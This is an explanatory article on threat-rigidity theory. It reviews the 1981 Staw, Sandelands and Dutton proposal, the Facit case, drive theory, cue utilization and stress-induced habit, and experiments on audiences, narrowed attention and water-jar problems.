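# Threat Rigidity and the Return to Well-Learned Responses under Stress

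## What threat-rigidity theory claims

According to threat-rigidity theory, a threat makes people, groups and organizations take in less information and leave decisions to fewer people, and both changes push them toward whatever response they have learned best. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) proposed the theory in *Threat rigidity effects in organizational behavior*, published in *Administrative Science Quarterly*. Management researchers have used it ever since to explain why firms in trouble often do more of what they were already doing.

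Facit AB, a Swedish maker of office equipment, responded to a crisis by protecting the product it knew best. *Organizations as Action Generators* (Starbuck, 1983) describes the case, drawing on an earlier study by Starbuck and Hedberg. By 1970 Facit employed 14,000 people. It sold typewriters, desks and calculators, but its top managers regarded mechanical calculators as the real business. In the 1960s they had borrowed heavily to build plants that made them better and more cheaply than any other company in the world. Then electronic calculators arrived, and demand for mechanical ones collapsed. The managers closed the typewriter and furniture factories to save the calculator factories. After two years of losses, with bankruptcy close, the board sold the company. The new managers discovered that demand for typewriters was at least three times what Facit could produce, and demand for furniture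 at least twice. Sales staff had been turning customers away. Under its new managers, Facit recovered in less than a year.

### From threat to dominant response

Staw and colleagues objected that most earlier research on adversity covered only organizations and took a "functional stance", treating responses to trouble as attempts to adapt and largely neglecting responses that make the trouble worse. They proposed a "general tendency for individuals, groups, and organizations to behave rigidly in threatening situations" (quoted in Martins's 2017 doctoral dissertation on the theory, *Threat Rigidity*).

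In this theory, a threat is a situation that people see as likely to harm something vital to them, their group or their organization. Amabile and Conti (1999), in *Changes in the Work Environment for Creativity During Downsizing*, give much the same definition and add that the event comes from outside. Because the definition depends on perception, a danger that people don't see is not a threat. Some of Facit's engineers and junior managers knew very well what electronics would do to the calculator trade, but that knowledge never reached the top. So for some years the company was in danger but its leaders didn't see it, and the theory makes no prediction about their behavior in that period.

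According to the theory, two changes follow when people perceive a threat. In restriction of information, people attend to fewer cues, use fewer sources and rely more on prior knowledge. Under this heading, Martins lists a narrower field of attention, simplified codes and fewer channels of communication. In constriction of control, decisions are made by fewer people, at higher ranks or through more formal procedures. Together, these changes favor the dominant response, the one a person is most likely to give in a situation because they have practised it most or gained most from it in the past.

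The 1981 paper presents this as a diagram, which Martins reproduces. A change in the environment produces a threat, which leads to both restriction of information and constriction of control. Arrows run from both to "rigidity in response". This may be because someone who notices fewer cues is less likely to notice that the situation differs from the last one, and a decision that involves fewer people meets fewer rival proposals. Two further arrows run from the rigid response back to the threat, one marked as reducing it and the other as intensifying it. If the old response works, the threat shrinks and the cycle ends. If it fails, the threat grows, and the theory predicts even less information, tighter control and more of the same response.

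Martins disputes part of this picture, arguing that restriction of information comes first and constriction of control follows, because managers who have begun to fear the flow of information tighten control to police it. He tested a version of this model in a survey of 210 foreign-trade professionals in Brazil during a financial crisis there, and reports finding the relationships he expected. The order remains open, because a survey can show that people who report one of these changes also tend to report the other, but it is weak evidence about which came first.

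His other complaint seems to me more damaging in its consequences than he makes it.

 

The 1981 paper, he points out, uses the same name for two things: continuing what one was already doing, and going back to something one used to do. The first may happen without any threat. In Starbuck's own account of Facit, organizations run on "behavior programs", standing routines that operate whether or not anything is wrong, and Facit had neglected electronics throughout its most profitable years. It decided to sacrifice its other product lines only when it was under threat. So we can't say that a threat caused rigidity unless we know how the same organization behaved before the threat.

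### Individuals, groups and organizations

In an individual, threat acts through stress and anxiety. *threat rigidity hypothesi* (2008), a set of study notes on the paper, lists the main effects as relying on prior expectations, having trouble absorbing new information, and attending to dominant cues while losing peripheral ones. Such a person misses warnings and fails to follow directions. Staw and colleagues based this part of the argument on laboratory research on stress, including drive theory, in which arousal strengthens whatever response is already strongest.

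The theory's prediction for groups is more complicated because it depends on whom the members blame and whether they think they can win. Suppose a rival cuts its prices and a sales team believes it can hold its customers. The theory predicts that the team will grow more cohesive as its ties to other groups weaken, rally behind its leader and press its members to agree. In seeking agreement, the team is also expected to ignore alternative solutions, play down dissent and give its dominant members more influence.

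Now suppose the same team believes that it lost its customers through its own mistakes, or that the rival is bound to win. According to Psych Safety's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, a summary of the paper, the prediction then reverses. Cohesion falls, the leader's position becomes unstable, dissent appears and control loosens. This half of the model, which later writers often forget, makes the theory harder to test, because either a rise or a fall in cohesion can fit it. Researchers can count either outcome as evidence only if they established beforehand what the members believed about the cause of the threat and their chances of overcoming it.

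Staw and colleagues also used their account of groups to question the psychologist Irving Janis's better-known theory of groupthink, which holds that cohesion leads to a wish to agree that overrides judgment. As Psych Safety notes, every case on which Janis built his theory involved an external threat, so those cases cannot be used to separate the effect of cohesion from the effect of threat. Staw and colleagues cited an experiment in which greater cohesion did not worsen decisions in the way Janis predicted. One experiment is not conclusive, but the result is consistent with the view that threat starts the process and cohesion is one of its results.

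In organizations, the typical threats are scarce resources, stronger competition and a shrinking market. Communication channels become overloaded, so the organization processes less information, simplifies its messages and falls back on what it already knows. Authority moves toward the top and procedures become more formal. Managers also cut costs and look for efficiencies, which has no obvious counterpart in the account of individuals. Amabile and Conti quote the paper's term for these changes, a "mechanistic shift", meaning a move toward running the organization through hierarchy and rules. The changes could plausibly reinforce one another, since sending more decisions to the top also sends more messages there, further overloading the channels.

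### When the old response is the right one

Staw and colleagues argued that rigidity can help or harm an organization, depending on the kind of change behind the threat. If the change is incremental and the situation still resembles earlier ones, a response that worked before will probably work again, and the organization benefits from using it quickly and with little debate. If the change is radical, earlier learning no longer applies and the same response makes the threat worse. According to Psych Safety, they described the effect as two-edged because it raises both an organization's chance of survival and its chance of extinction.

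Later writers have often overlooked this condition. Sutcliffe and Vogus (2003), in *Organizing for Resilience*, remark that "threat rigidity" has become a pejorative term, which its originators plainly did not intend. Martins argues that rigid responses to a crisis are entirely counterproductive because a crisis is by definition unlike anything that came before. That follows only if "crisis" is reserved for unfamiliar events, and the 1981 theory covers familiar threats too.

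Other restatements keep the condition but do not separate a threat's familiarity from its size. Plotnick and Turoff (2014), in *Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis*, accept that learned responses can be effective and say that rigidity is often maladaptive when a threat is large, unforeseen and new. A threat can have one of these properties without the others. A hospital in an earthquake zone may face an enormous threat for which it has drilled every year, and the practised response is probably the best one available. A small change in technology can make all of a firm's expertise useless. By the logic of the 1981 argument, the value of a learned response depends on whether the old learning still applies, and size matters mostly because very large events are less likely to have precedents.

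Managers have to act on their own judgment of whether a threat is familiar, and that judgment can be wrong. Facit's managers, for example, had spent years dealing with competitors, and they treated electronic calculators as one more form of competition and kept planning gradually. They had no routine for gathering information from people who were buying electronic calculators. Restricting information makes an old response more likely, and it can also hide evidence that the response no longer fits. An organization cannot simply decide to be rigid in familiar crises and flexible in new ones, because it is bad at telling the two apart under threat.

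Sutcliffe and Vogus object to a different part of the theory, which they read as claiming that threat always produces rigidity. They argue that organizations with broad skills, spare resources and confidence in their abilities can respond to a threat by considering more information and handing decisions to whoever knows most about the problem. They cite Meyer's 1982 study of hospitals during a doctors' strike, in which centralization and rigid job descriptions were associated with poorer adjustment. Their objection is somewhat unfair, because the theory predicts looser control in groups that blame themselves. It is stronger against the theory's account of organizations, where the best-known condition concerns whether rigidity helps rather than which organizations will avoid it.

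### A hypothesis assembled from existing studies

The 1981 paper reported no new data. Staw and colleagues based their argument on experiments on stress in individuals, research on cohesion and conformity in groups, and studies of crisis and retrenchment in organizations. Much of the evidence on individuals dated from the 1940s and 1950s.

The claim that a similar effect appears at all three levels was therefore a hypothesis. Similar words in three literatures do not establish a common mechanism, and Staw and colleagues conceded that the literatures' notions of threat and control overlapped but were not equivalent, which made their conclusions more speculative than they would have liked. Control in a company, for example, can move from a branch office to headquarters, but an individual has no such hierarchy, so constriction of control must mean something else for a frightened person, if it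 means anything. An experiment on anxious students may therefore support the account of individuals but provide little evidence about boards of directors.

Researchers differ considerably on how well later evidence supports the theory. Amabile and Conti wrote in 1999 that its prediction of dysfunction under radical change had received considerable support, mainly from studies of organizational crisis. In 2017, Martins found very few direct tests and described their results as mixed overall. This may be partly because researchers have not always tested what the original paper proposed. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) report that much of the literature has not been faithful to the paper's core arguments.

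### Three claims that need separate evidence

Threat-rigidity theory makes three claims that short summaries tend to combine: under threat, attention narrows, control centralizes, and behavior becomes more habitual. *Reexamining threat rigidity* (Plotnick, Turoff and Van Den Eede, 2009), for instance, states the thesis in a single sentence, in which constriction of control and restriction of information result in a rigid response. That sentence summarizes the 1981 paper accurately, but combining the claims makes it easy to treat evidence for one as evidence for the others, when one can be true without the others.

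To show that threat narrows attention, a researcher has to measure which cues people notice or how many sources they consult. People who notice less may still do something they have never done before, as someone in a panic sometimes does. They may also perform better by ignoring other cues if the one they focus on is the important one.

Centralization concerns who makes decisions, and it can accompany either old or new behavior. A chief executive may take decisions away from divisional managers to force through a change they would have blocked. A firm can also leave authority where it was while every department continues its usual routine.

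The claim about habit is the hardest to establish, because habitual and goal-directed actions can look identical from outside, even when they are repeated. Psychologists call an action habitual when a situation triggers it regardless of what its outcome is now worth, and goal-directed when a person chooses it for the outcome they expect. Facit's managers stayed with mechanical calculators because they believed that their customers liked the machines and would switch to electronics only slowly. They were wrong, partly because the company had stopped looking for information in the right places. But better information might have changed their minds, which one would not expect if they were acting out of habit.

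## Why threat might favor the best-learned response

Psychologists have offered three main explanations of why a person under threat might return to the response they have learned best. Suppose a driver who is late for a meeting turns left at a familiar junction, towards her old office, although the office moved last week and is now to the right. According to drive theory, which Staw and colleagues used in their 1981 paper, arousal strengthened her tendency to make each turn, but strengthened the practised one more. According to the cue-utilization hypothesis, arousal narrowed her attention, so she missed a sign that would have reminded her of the move. A more recent explanation is that she knew where the office was, but worrying about the meeting took up the memory she needed for planning, so she turned left out of habit.

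The mistake is the same under each explanation, so watching her make it wouldn't show which one is right. To avoid repeating it, she might need more practice at turning right, a bigger sign, or less on her mind, depending on the explanation.

### Drive theory

Drive theory began with the Yale psychologist Clark Hull, in *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries*, and earlier works, and his student Kenneth Spence developed it. It has two main quantities. Habit strength is a number between 0 and 1 that grows with each rewarded repetition of a response, by smaller and smaller steps. Drive is a general state of need, such as hunger. Hull's full formula also includes the intensity of the stimulus, the size of the reward and the delay before it arrives, but the usual short version is:

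response tendency = drive × habit strength

Drive multiplies the habit strength of every response by the same factor, so raising drive widens the gap between the strongest response and its rivals. If the dominant response has a habit strength of 0.6 and a rival has 0.4, their tendencies differ by 0.2 when drive is 1. When drive is 2, the tendencies are 1.2 and 0.8, and the gap is 0.4.

Turning that gap into a probability requires a rule for how people choose. A convenient one is:

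P(dominant) = 1 / (1 + exp(−5 × drive × 0.2))

The 0.2 is the difference in habit strength, and the 5 sets how strongly the gap affects choice. Doubling drive from 1 to 2 raises the probability of the dominant response from 0.73 to 0.88. Errors therefore fall from 27 to 12 in 100 if the dominant response is correct, and correct answers fall by the same amount if it is wrong.

This choice rule is only an illustration, and Hull had a different one. He supposed that every tendency fluctuates from moment to moment, and that the animal makes whichever response is strongest at that instant, provided it exceeds a threshold. The result is much the same as long as the fluctuations don't grow with drive, because drive widens the gap between the tendencies and the fluctuations are then less likely to reverse their order. But the prediction does depend on the rule. If people chose each response in proportion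 to its share of the total, they would choose the dominant one 60% of the time at any level of drive, since doubling both tendencies leaves their shares unchanged. *Social Facilitation of Dominant Responses by the Presence of an Audience* (1968) tests Robert Zajonc's proposal that the company of others raises drive. In it, Cottrell, Sekerak and colleagues state the theory's assumption loosely enough to cover either rule, saying that a response becomes more probable as its tendency grows relative to its rivals.

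Zinbarg and Revelle (1989) explain in *Personality and Conditioning* that the theory predicts anxiety will hurt performance early in a task whose correct response starts out weak, and help later, once repetition has made that response the strongest. In the example, suppose practice lifts the correct response from 0.4 to 0.8 while the wrong one stays at 0.6. The gap is still 0.2, but it now favors the correct response, so the same doubling of drive makes that response more likely. Anxious learners should therefore start behind calm ones and finish ahead of them. This prediction is more specific than the general claim that stress impairs thinking, which gives no reason to expect anxious learners to overtake calm ones.

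Spence's changes made the theory easier to apply to threat. According to *Kenneth Spence*, a teaching page from the University of Texas at El Paso, he based drive on an internal emotional response and added drive to the value of the expected reward, whereas Hull had multiplied the two. Multiplying means that a response with no expected reward has no tendency to occur, however strong the drive, while adding allows fear alone to energize it. Spence and his collaborators treated anxiety as one source of drive, but noted that anxious and calm people differ reliably in drive only under stress, such as a painful stimulus or instructions that threaten their self-esteem.

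One of Hull's own corollaries works against the prediction about threat. He held that a habit formed at one intensity of drive is weaker when the animal is tested at another. A routine learned in calm conditions would then be weaker in an emergency. If habits lost half their strength when drive doubled, the two effects in the example would cancel exactly, and the dominant response would be no more likely than before. The corollary also implies that people should practise emergency procedures in conditions similar to an emergency, which many organizations do for other reasons.

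The evidence on anxiety and performance is fairly favorable to drive theory, though less so than it once seemed. Zinbarg and Revelle judged that most of it supported the Spences' predictions. But in their own four experiments, where people had to learn when to respond and when to hold back, anxiety hindered impulsive people more than unimpulsive ones, and in two of the experiments it helped the unimpulsive ones. Drive theory has no term for impulsivity, so it is incomplete. Glaser (1982) argued that social psychologists had ignored many studies that appeared to contradict the drive explanation of audience effects, and that the theory itself was problematic.

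### Narrowed attention and the Yerkes-Dodson law

Drive theory is about the strength of responses, whereas *The effect of emotion on cue utilization and the organization of behavior* (Easterbrook, 1959) is about the information that guides them. Easterbrook proposed that as arousal rises, an animal or person uses a smaller range of cues. According to Mather, Clewett and colleagues (2015), in *Norepinephrine ignites local hotspots of neuronal excitation*, his interest began with a rough skydiving landing, after which his sense of space and time seemed to shrink and then slowly expand again.

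The hypothesis depends on the order in which cues drop out, which Kahneman (1973) explains in *Attention and Effort*. At low arousal, people take in cues uncritically, including irrelevant ones. As arousal rises, they become more selective and drop the irrelevant cues first, so performance improves. If arousal keeps rising, the range of cues narrows until they start losing ones they need, and performance gets worse. A simple task needs few cues, so people can tolerate more arousal before their performance declines.

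Narrowed attention favors the best-learned response only if people still notice the cues that trigger it and miss the ones that mark the situation as different. That must often be true, since the familiar features of a situation tend to be prominent and the unfamiliar ones easy to overlook. But some prominent cues, such as a fire alarm, signal that the normal routine no longer applies.

Easterbrook meant his hypothesis to explain the Yerkes-Dodson law. As Kahneman states the law, performance on any task rises and then falls as arousal increases (an inverted U), and it peaks at a lower level of arousal for complex tasks. The experiment behind the law found a narrower relation, between the strength of an electric shock and the speed of learning. Yerkes and Dodson (1908), in *The Relation of Strength of Stimulus to Rapidity of Habit-Formation*, trained 40 mice to enter a white box and avoid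 a black one, shocking any mouse that started into the black box. They varied the strength of the shock, and they made the boxes easier or harder to tell apart by changing the difference in brightness. They counted the trials each mouse needed before it made no errors for three days running.

Yerkes and Dodson had expected mice to learn faster with stronger shocks, up to the point of injury. The easy task roughly matched this expectation, with the fastest learning at the strongest of the five shocks, 420 units on their scale. On the medium task, mice learned faster at 300 units than at a much weaker or much stronger shock. On the hard task, they learned fastest at 195 units. The samples were tiny, with four mice per shock strength on the easy and medium tasks. The clearest evidence of an inverted U comes from the hard task, which used only two mice per strength and eight in total.

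The easy task showed no downturn. Yerkes and Dodson suspected that one would appear at higher intensities, but they did not want to injure the animals by looking for it. The later curve bends down for simple tasks too, which they never observed. It also plots performance against arousal, whereas they measured how fast a mouse learned something new at different shock strengths. Teigen (1994), in *Yerkes-Dodson*, traces how the law changed as later generations restated it.

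This difference matters for threat rigidity because the mice had no old response to fall back on, apart from whatever preference they brought to the box. The shock also punished errors, so a stronger one gave them more reason to learn as well as more reason to be afraid. A threatened manager usually gets no such clear signal after each wrong choice. The paper comes closest to threat rigidity in observing that the mice chose just as quickly with strong shocks as with weak ones, but with less care and deliberation.

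Kahneman called the original experiment crude but thought its conclusions held very widely, and some of the later evidence is impressive. Loud noise and lack of sleep each make people worse at a complex task in which they respond to a series of signals. With both, people do better than with lack of sleep alone, which makes sense if noise raises the arousal that sleep loss has lowered. Feedback on their performance normally helps people, but it makes the harm from noise worse, presumably because the two together raise arousal too far. But unless researchers measure arousal separately, they can place any improvement to the left of the inverted U's peak and any decline to the right, so no result can count against the curve.

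Drive theory fits the mouse results less well than the cue hypothesis does. The theory multiplies drive by habit strength, so if habit strengths stay fixed, more drive should either help or hurt performance throughout. It does not predict that a moderate shock will work better than both a weak and a strong one.

Kahneman accepted that high arousal narrows attention but doubted that narrowing could explain everything. He thought it unlikely that drowsy people perform badly because they are too open to their surroundings. Very agitated people are also easily distracted, although the hypothesis implies that they should concentrate best. He resolved this by distinguishing how narrow attention is from how steady it is. Attention that is narrow but keeps shifting can land on many things and still miss most of what matters. An agitated person might therefore be less likely to stick to any one response,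 old or new, so this part of the evidence points away from rigidity. Orehek (2009), in *The Role of Epistemic Motivation in the Link Between Arousal and Focus*, concluded from eight studies that the hypothesis needs serious qualification, because arousal does not always narrow attention.

### From goals to habits

Stress may also move people from goal-directed control, in which they act to achieve an outcome, to habitual control, in which the situation alone triggers the action. *Stress diminishes outcome but enhances response representations during instrumental learning* (Meier, Staresina and colleagues, 2022) describes the goal-directed system as learning links between a situation, an action and an outcome, and the habitual system as linking only the situation and the action. Someone buying toothpaste for the first time compares the products, but after several purchases reaches for the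 usual tube without thinking. If the shop runs out of it, the person has to go back to choosing.

Researchers distinguish goal-directed from habitual control by changing the value of an outcome. Ness and Calabrese (2015) describe the standard test in *Stress Effects on Multiple Memory System Interactions*. An animal learns two actions, each of which earns a different food. It then eats as much as it likes of one food, which makes that food less attractive. Finally, it can perform either action, but neither produces food. An animal under goal-directed control favors the action that used to earn the other food, while one under habitual control shows no such preference. Researchers must withhold the food during this test because otherwise the animal could learn from the test itself that one action now earns something it doesn't want.

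This sense of "habit" is stricter than Hull's. In his theory, a response can be dominant because it has often brought the animal a reward, and the animal may still be making it to get the reward. Evidence that stress strengthens dominant responses therefore does not by itself show that stress makes people act out of habit.

The usual argument for why stress would favor habit is that planning depends on working memory, the small store of information a person can keep in mind while using it. Kahneman gives mental arithmetic as an example of a task that loads this store heavily, because one has to hold the original problem, the partial results and the next step, and even a brief pause can mean starting again. Goal-directed choice makes similar demands, since a person has to keep in mind several options, what each would lead to and what that is worth. A habit needs only the link from situation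 to action. If worry takes up part of working memory, planning should fail first, and the person should fall back on habit.

Each step of this argument needs evidence, including the claim that stress reduces working memory. Much of the early evidence concerned arousal and short-term recall. In experiments that Kahneman reviews, bursts of noise during learning often made people worse at recalling the material immediately, although they forgot it more slowly afterwards. He suggests that arousal may act directly on how memories form, or that aroused people may rehearse the material more actively, which improves later recall but worsens immediate recall. If the second explanation is right, arousal changes how people use their capacity without reducing it.

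Stress could also cause a shift toward habit by strengthening the link between situation and action, without impairing planning. Meier and colleagues designed their experiment to distinguish this effect from impaired planning and found signs of both. The working-memory argument explains only the impaired planning.

### Where the explanations disagree

The explanations are compatible, since all three processes could operate in the same person on the same occasion. But the explanations make different predictions about the effect of increased stress.

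| | Drive theory | Cue utilization | Shift to habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new task | Worse while a wrong response is strongest, then better once practice puts the right one ahead | Worse only if the task needs many cues | Worse if the task needs planning, with old habits intruding where the situation looks familiar |
| An easy task | Better | Better until arousal is very high, then worse | Little change, unless the outcome has lost its value |
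| A person with a large working memory | No protection | No clear prediction | Some protection |

Drive theory and the cue hypothesis differ partly in how they define an easy task. In drive theory, a task is easy when the correct response is already the strongest, and in the cue hypothesis, when it requires few cues. An experienced air traffic controller has practised the right responses thousands of times but has to watch many things at once. Drive theory predicts that moderate stress will help the controller, while the cue hypothesis gives more reason to worry that it will hurt performance. Experiments that vary practice and the number of cues separately are therefore more informative than those that compare an easy task with a hard one.

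If stress made people better at resisting a strong but wrong response, that would count against drive theory. The Stroop test is a good way to check. People see the names of colors printed in ink of a different color, such as the word "red" in green ink, and have to name the ink color. Reading the word is by far the more practised response, so higher drive should make the task harder. Yet Kahneman cites several studies in which people did better at it in loud noise. The cue hypothesis can explain this, if the printed word is an irrelevant cue that aroused people ignore. The result is also hard to reconcile with the shift to habit, assuming that noise takes up working memory as worry does.

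The result isn't decisive. Stimulant drugs, which also raise arousal, did not have quite the same effect on the test as noise. Houston and Jones, who ran one of the noise studies, suggested that struggling to ignore the noise helps people resist the urge to read. Kahneman concluded that researchers should attribute a change to arousal only when several different ways of raising arousal produce it. That standard is just as useful for claims about threat, which researchers have studied under conditions as different as noise and bankruptcy.

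Evidence that arousal leads people to make more use of peripheral cues would count against the cue hypothesis. This does happen when "peripheral" means at the edge of vision. In an experiment by Cornsweet, people used a cue at the edge of their vision more effectively when the signal it announced was linked to a shock. Mather and colleagues therefore argue that arousal strengthens whatever already has priority, either because it is conspicuous or because it serves a goal, regardless of its position, and weakens the rest. In one experiment they describe, people heard either a disturbing or a neutral sound and then saw a brief flash of letters, some dark and some pale. They reported more of the dark letters and fewer of the pale ones after the disturbing sound than after the neutral sound.

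This revision fits the evidence better but is harder to refute, since a researcher who sees which cues people kept can always conclude that those had priority. Researchers can avoid this problem by setting the priorities in advance, as the experiment with the letters did. The revision also weakens the case for rigidity, because arousal should make people more likely to notice an unfamiliar warning if it has high priority.

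The critical test of a shift to habit is whether stressed people keep repeating an action after its outcome loses its value. If they repeat a practised action more than calm people do, but stop just as readily once they no longer want what it produces, they were pursuing a goal, and the repetition needs another explanation. The separate claim about working memory would be doubtful if people with large working memories shifted toward habit as much as everyone else, or if giving unstressed people a list of numbers to remember had no effect on their planning.

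### Habit as an economy

Falling back on habit under threat may also be a sensible use of limited time and thought. Herbert Simon argued that the nervous system deals with one thing at a time, although an organism has many needs and faces threats it can't predict. The organism therefore needs a way to interrupt what it is doing when an urgent need arises, and Simon thought emotion had the properties of such a mechanism. An organism that always finished reasoning before it reacted would sometimes react too late. Hanoch and Vitouch (2004), in *When less is more*, reconsider the Yerkes-Dodson law along similar lines and treat narrowed attention as potentially useful in the right environment.

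A hypothetical example shows when habit is the better choice. Suppose that habit gives the right answer 80% of the time and deliberation 95%, that a right answer earns 100 points, and that deliberating takes four seconds. Deliberation then earns 15 more points than habit on average, before any penalty for delay. If the penalty is 1 point per second, deliberation is still better. If a threat raises the penalty to 5 points per second, deliberating loses 20 points, and habit is better even though it is wrong more often. But if the situation has changed so much that habit is right only 30% of the time, deliberation earns 65 more points before the penalty and is better even under threat.

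The numbers match Staw and colleagues' view that rigidity works well against familiar threats. Someone under time pressure who thinks a habitual response has an 80% chance of being right, when the chance is really 30%, will choose it for what looks like a good reason.

If stressed people are economizing rather than unable to do better, they should change their behavior when it becomes worthwhile. Some of the evidence on attention suggests that they do. In a study by Bursill, people working in extreme heat and humidity neglected signals at the edge of their vision, but stopped neglecting them when the experimenter emphasized their importance. Hockey found that people in loud noise neglected such signals because they seldom detected any there, which made the signals seem less important. Kahneman, who reports both results, concluded that arousal changes how people allocate attention and does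 not impair peripheral vision itself. He also cites studies in which people in loud noise worked faster but made more errors, which seems to reflect a change in how they balance speed and accuracy.

The economy argument is much less convincing when there is plenty of time. Meier and colleagues put participants through a mock job interview and gave them the learning task afterwards. A tendency toward habit that outlasts the emergency saves no time, although it could still be reasonable if one danger often follows another.

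## Experiments on attention and practised responses under pressure

Researchers have most often tested drive theory by having people perform a task while others watch. This approach is based on Robert Zajonc's 1965 proposal that the presence of others raises drive. As Seitchik (2016) explains, their presence should then improve performance on simple or well-learned tasks and impair it on complex or half-learned ones, where the dominant response is probably wrong. Researchers had reported both effects for decades, and Zajonc's proposal seemed to explain them. Only a few articles a year had appeared on the subject since 1920, but the number rose sharply after his paper.

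Being watched is a weak kind of pressure and often not a threat, but researchers can add it to almost any task, including tasks where they already know which response is dominant.

### Audiences and dominant responses

*Social enhancement and impairment of performance in the cockroach* (Zajonc, Heingartner and Herman, 1969) reports the best-known of these experiments. Cockroaches run from light, so when the researchers put a bright light at one end of a straight runway and the goal at the other, the animals' strongest tendency took them straight to the goal. In a maze, several tendencies compete and only one leads out, so strengthening all of them should delay the right one.

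The times matched the prediction. On the runway, cockroaches typically took 63 seconds alone and 39 seconds with other cockroaches watching. In the maze, they took 221 seconds alone and 297 with an audience. Only ten cockroaches ran in each of these four conditions. As Halfmann, Bredehöft and Häusser (2020) point out in *Replicating Roaches*, Zajonc and colleagues never tested whether the audience had a different effect in the two tasks. They reported a significant difference only after pooling the cockroaches that had an audience with those that ran together.

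Halfmann and colleagues rebuilt the apparatus, registered their plan in advance and tested 120 cockroaches. The audience slowed the animals by 1.00 standard deviation in the maze and even more, by 2.41, on the runway. On average they took 165 seconds with an audience and 50 without.

This result casts doubt on the original study but is weaker evidence for the opposite effect. Halfmann and colleagues used a different species, and so many animals performed poorly that the researchers had to lower the required number of successful trials from eight to two. The large effect, 2.41 standard deviations, also suggests that the audience did more than raise drive. Cockroaches communicate by smell, and air holes connected the audience's boxes to the track. Halfmann and colleagues think the distraction may have been strong enough to disrupt even the easy task. Cockroaches also don't learn to run from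 light by practice, so the experiment concerns strong responses in general, whereas threat-rigidity theory is mostly about learned ones.

Experiments on people have come closer to testing practised responses. In a 1968 experiment by Cottrell and colleagues, people pronounced some nonsense words many times and others only once or twice. They then tried to identify words flashed too briefly to read. On the key trials no word appeared, so their guesses showed which words they were most disposed to say. They guessed the well-practised words more often when others were watching than when they were alone, but not when the others wore blindfolds. The participants therefore seem to have reacted to the possibility of being judged, which is closer to a threat than mere company is.

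The presence of other people has a real but small effect on performance. Bond and Titus (1983), in *Social facilitation*, combined 241 studies of nearly 24,000 people and found that the presence of others improved performance on simple tasks by 0.32 standard deviations and worsened it on complex ones by 0.20. At those effect sizes, a randomly chosen person working around others would outperform a randomly chosen person working alone about 59% of the time on a simple task and about 44% of the time on a complex one. In a typical experiment, the presence of others explained between 0.3% and 3% of the variation in performance.

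Drive theory predicts the direction of both effects, but it is hard to reconcile with Bond and Titus's finding that the presence of others raised physiological arousal only when the task was complex. If so, arousal can't explain why people did simple tasks faster in company. The improvement in accuracy on simple tasks was also small enough that unpublished null results could account for it.

A newer meta-analysis, *Moving in the presence of others*, covers 82 studies of physical tasks with 7,008 participants. The presence of others generally improved performance on tasks that depend on physical condition, but results were mixed for tasks that require coordination under time pressure or with great precision. Someone pedalling an exercise bike has no rival responses to choose between and may try harder when others are watching, so better performance on such a task may not be evidence about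 habit.

### Missed signals and unfinished searches

To test whether threat narrows attention, researchers usually have people do a central task while watching for signals at the edge of their vision. Weltman, Smith and Egstrom did this in *Perceptual Narrowing during Simulated Pressure Chamber Exposure* (1971). They put people in a pressure chamber and led them to believe that the pressure was rising to that of a 60-foot dive. These people were more anxious than a control group and missed more of the peripheral lights, but did about as well on the central task. Because the pressure actually stayed normal throughout, the difference must have come from what they believed.

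That is good evidence that attention narrows, but it does not show whether frightened people are unable to notice the lights or give them a lower priority. Frightened divers might notice the lights if told that they mattered, as the people in Bursill's heat experiment did.

Keinan's 1987 experiment measured how much information people gathered before they decided. He gave 101 undergraduates decision problems on a computer, which let him track how they went through the alternatives. Some were threatened with an electric shock they could control, some with a shock they could not control, and the rest were not threatened. Both threatened groups were more likely to answer before they had considered every alternative, and they went through the alternatives less systematically, with no difference between those who could control the shock and those who could not. People who scanned the alternatives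 poorly also tended to get the answers wrong.

Keinan set no time limit, so his result is harder to explain as a sensible way of saving time, though someone who expects a shock may want the session to end. The experiment supports threat-rigidity theory's claim that threat restricts information, and does so more directly than the studies of peripheral lights. It doesn't support the claim that people return to well-learned responses, because Keinan's students had no established answer to return to, and jumping around among the alternatives is, if anything, less routine than going through them in order.

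Poor decisions under stress do not always come from failing to examine the options properly. *Balancing Automatic-Controlled Behaviors and Emotional-Salience States* reports a meta-analysis of decisions under uncertainty, which found that stress affected decisions only where chasing rewards and taking risks was a disadvantage. One possible explanation is that people decide unsystematically under stress. Another is that stress makes large, immediate rewards more attractive, in which case people could look at every option and still choose badly.

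### Keeping a long method when a short one works

The water-jar task gives people a practised response and then makes it unnecessary. They have three jars of known size and unlimited water, and have to measure out a given amount. Abraham Luchins, who published a large set of experiments with the task in 1942, began with several problems that people could solve only by a long method: fill jar B, pour off enough to fill A once, then enough to fill C twice. Later problems allowed a short method as well, and one allowed only the short method. These are typical examples:

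| Stage | A | B | C | Wanted | Long method (B − A − 2C) | Short method (A − C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 21 | 127 | 3 | 100 | Works | Gives 18 |
| Test | 23 | 49 | 3 | 20 | Works | Works |
| Only the short method works | 28 | 76 | 3 | 25 | Gives 42 | Works |

People who have done the practice problems often miss the short method, even without stress, while people who haven't done them tend to see it at once. Shulman (1951) reports in *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving* that first-year college students in one of Luchins's groups used the long method for 77% of their solutions to the first two test problems.

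Emory Cowen tested whether stress makes this worse in a doctoral thesis that he published as an article in 1952. According to Shulman, one group of participants was mildly frustrated by failing to solve a problem. Two other groups took what they thought was a personality test and came to expect bad news about themselves. Cowen then told one of these groups about flaws in their personalities and praised the other. The frustrated group kept to the long method more than a control group did, and the criticised group kept to it more than any other group, including the one he praised.

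Cowen's experiment is better than most of its kind because it included a group that was praised. Both personality-test groups had waited for the same bad news, so they were presumably equally tense beforehand, and the difference between them probably depended on whether the bad news came. By 1950, three other researchers had obtained similar results using insults, unsolvable puzzles and alarming personality reports. Shulman reports that Cowen's differences were significant but does not give their size.

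Shulman also objected to the task itself. Someone who has learned the long method can finish a problem with it in seconds, and looking for a shorter one might well take more time, so an anxious person who wants to get the experiment over with could have a good reason to keep using it. This objection is much weaker for problems that only the short method solves, and there the evidence is mixed but mostly favorable. Richard Christie found that frustrated people tried the long method more often on such a problem. Robert Harris found that stressed people took longer to solve one, although they had been no more likely than calm people to use the long method while it still worked. His result suggests that stress makes a habit harder to abandon only once it has stopped working.

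*Personal Need for Structure, the Einstellung Task, and the Effects of Stress* (1998) describes a later experiment with the same task on 172 people, some of whom had a stronger preference than others for order and predictability. Under stress, people with a strong preference were more likely to settle into the long method, but the preference did not predict who persisted with it, whether or not they were stressed. This is nearly the reverse of Harris's pattern, though it compares people with different personalities, not simply stressed and calm people.

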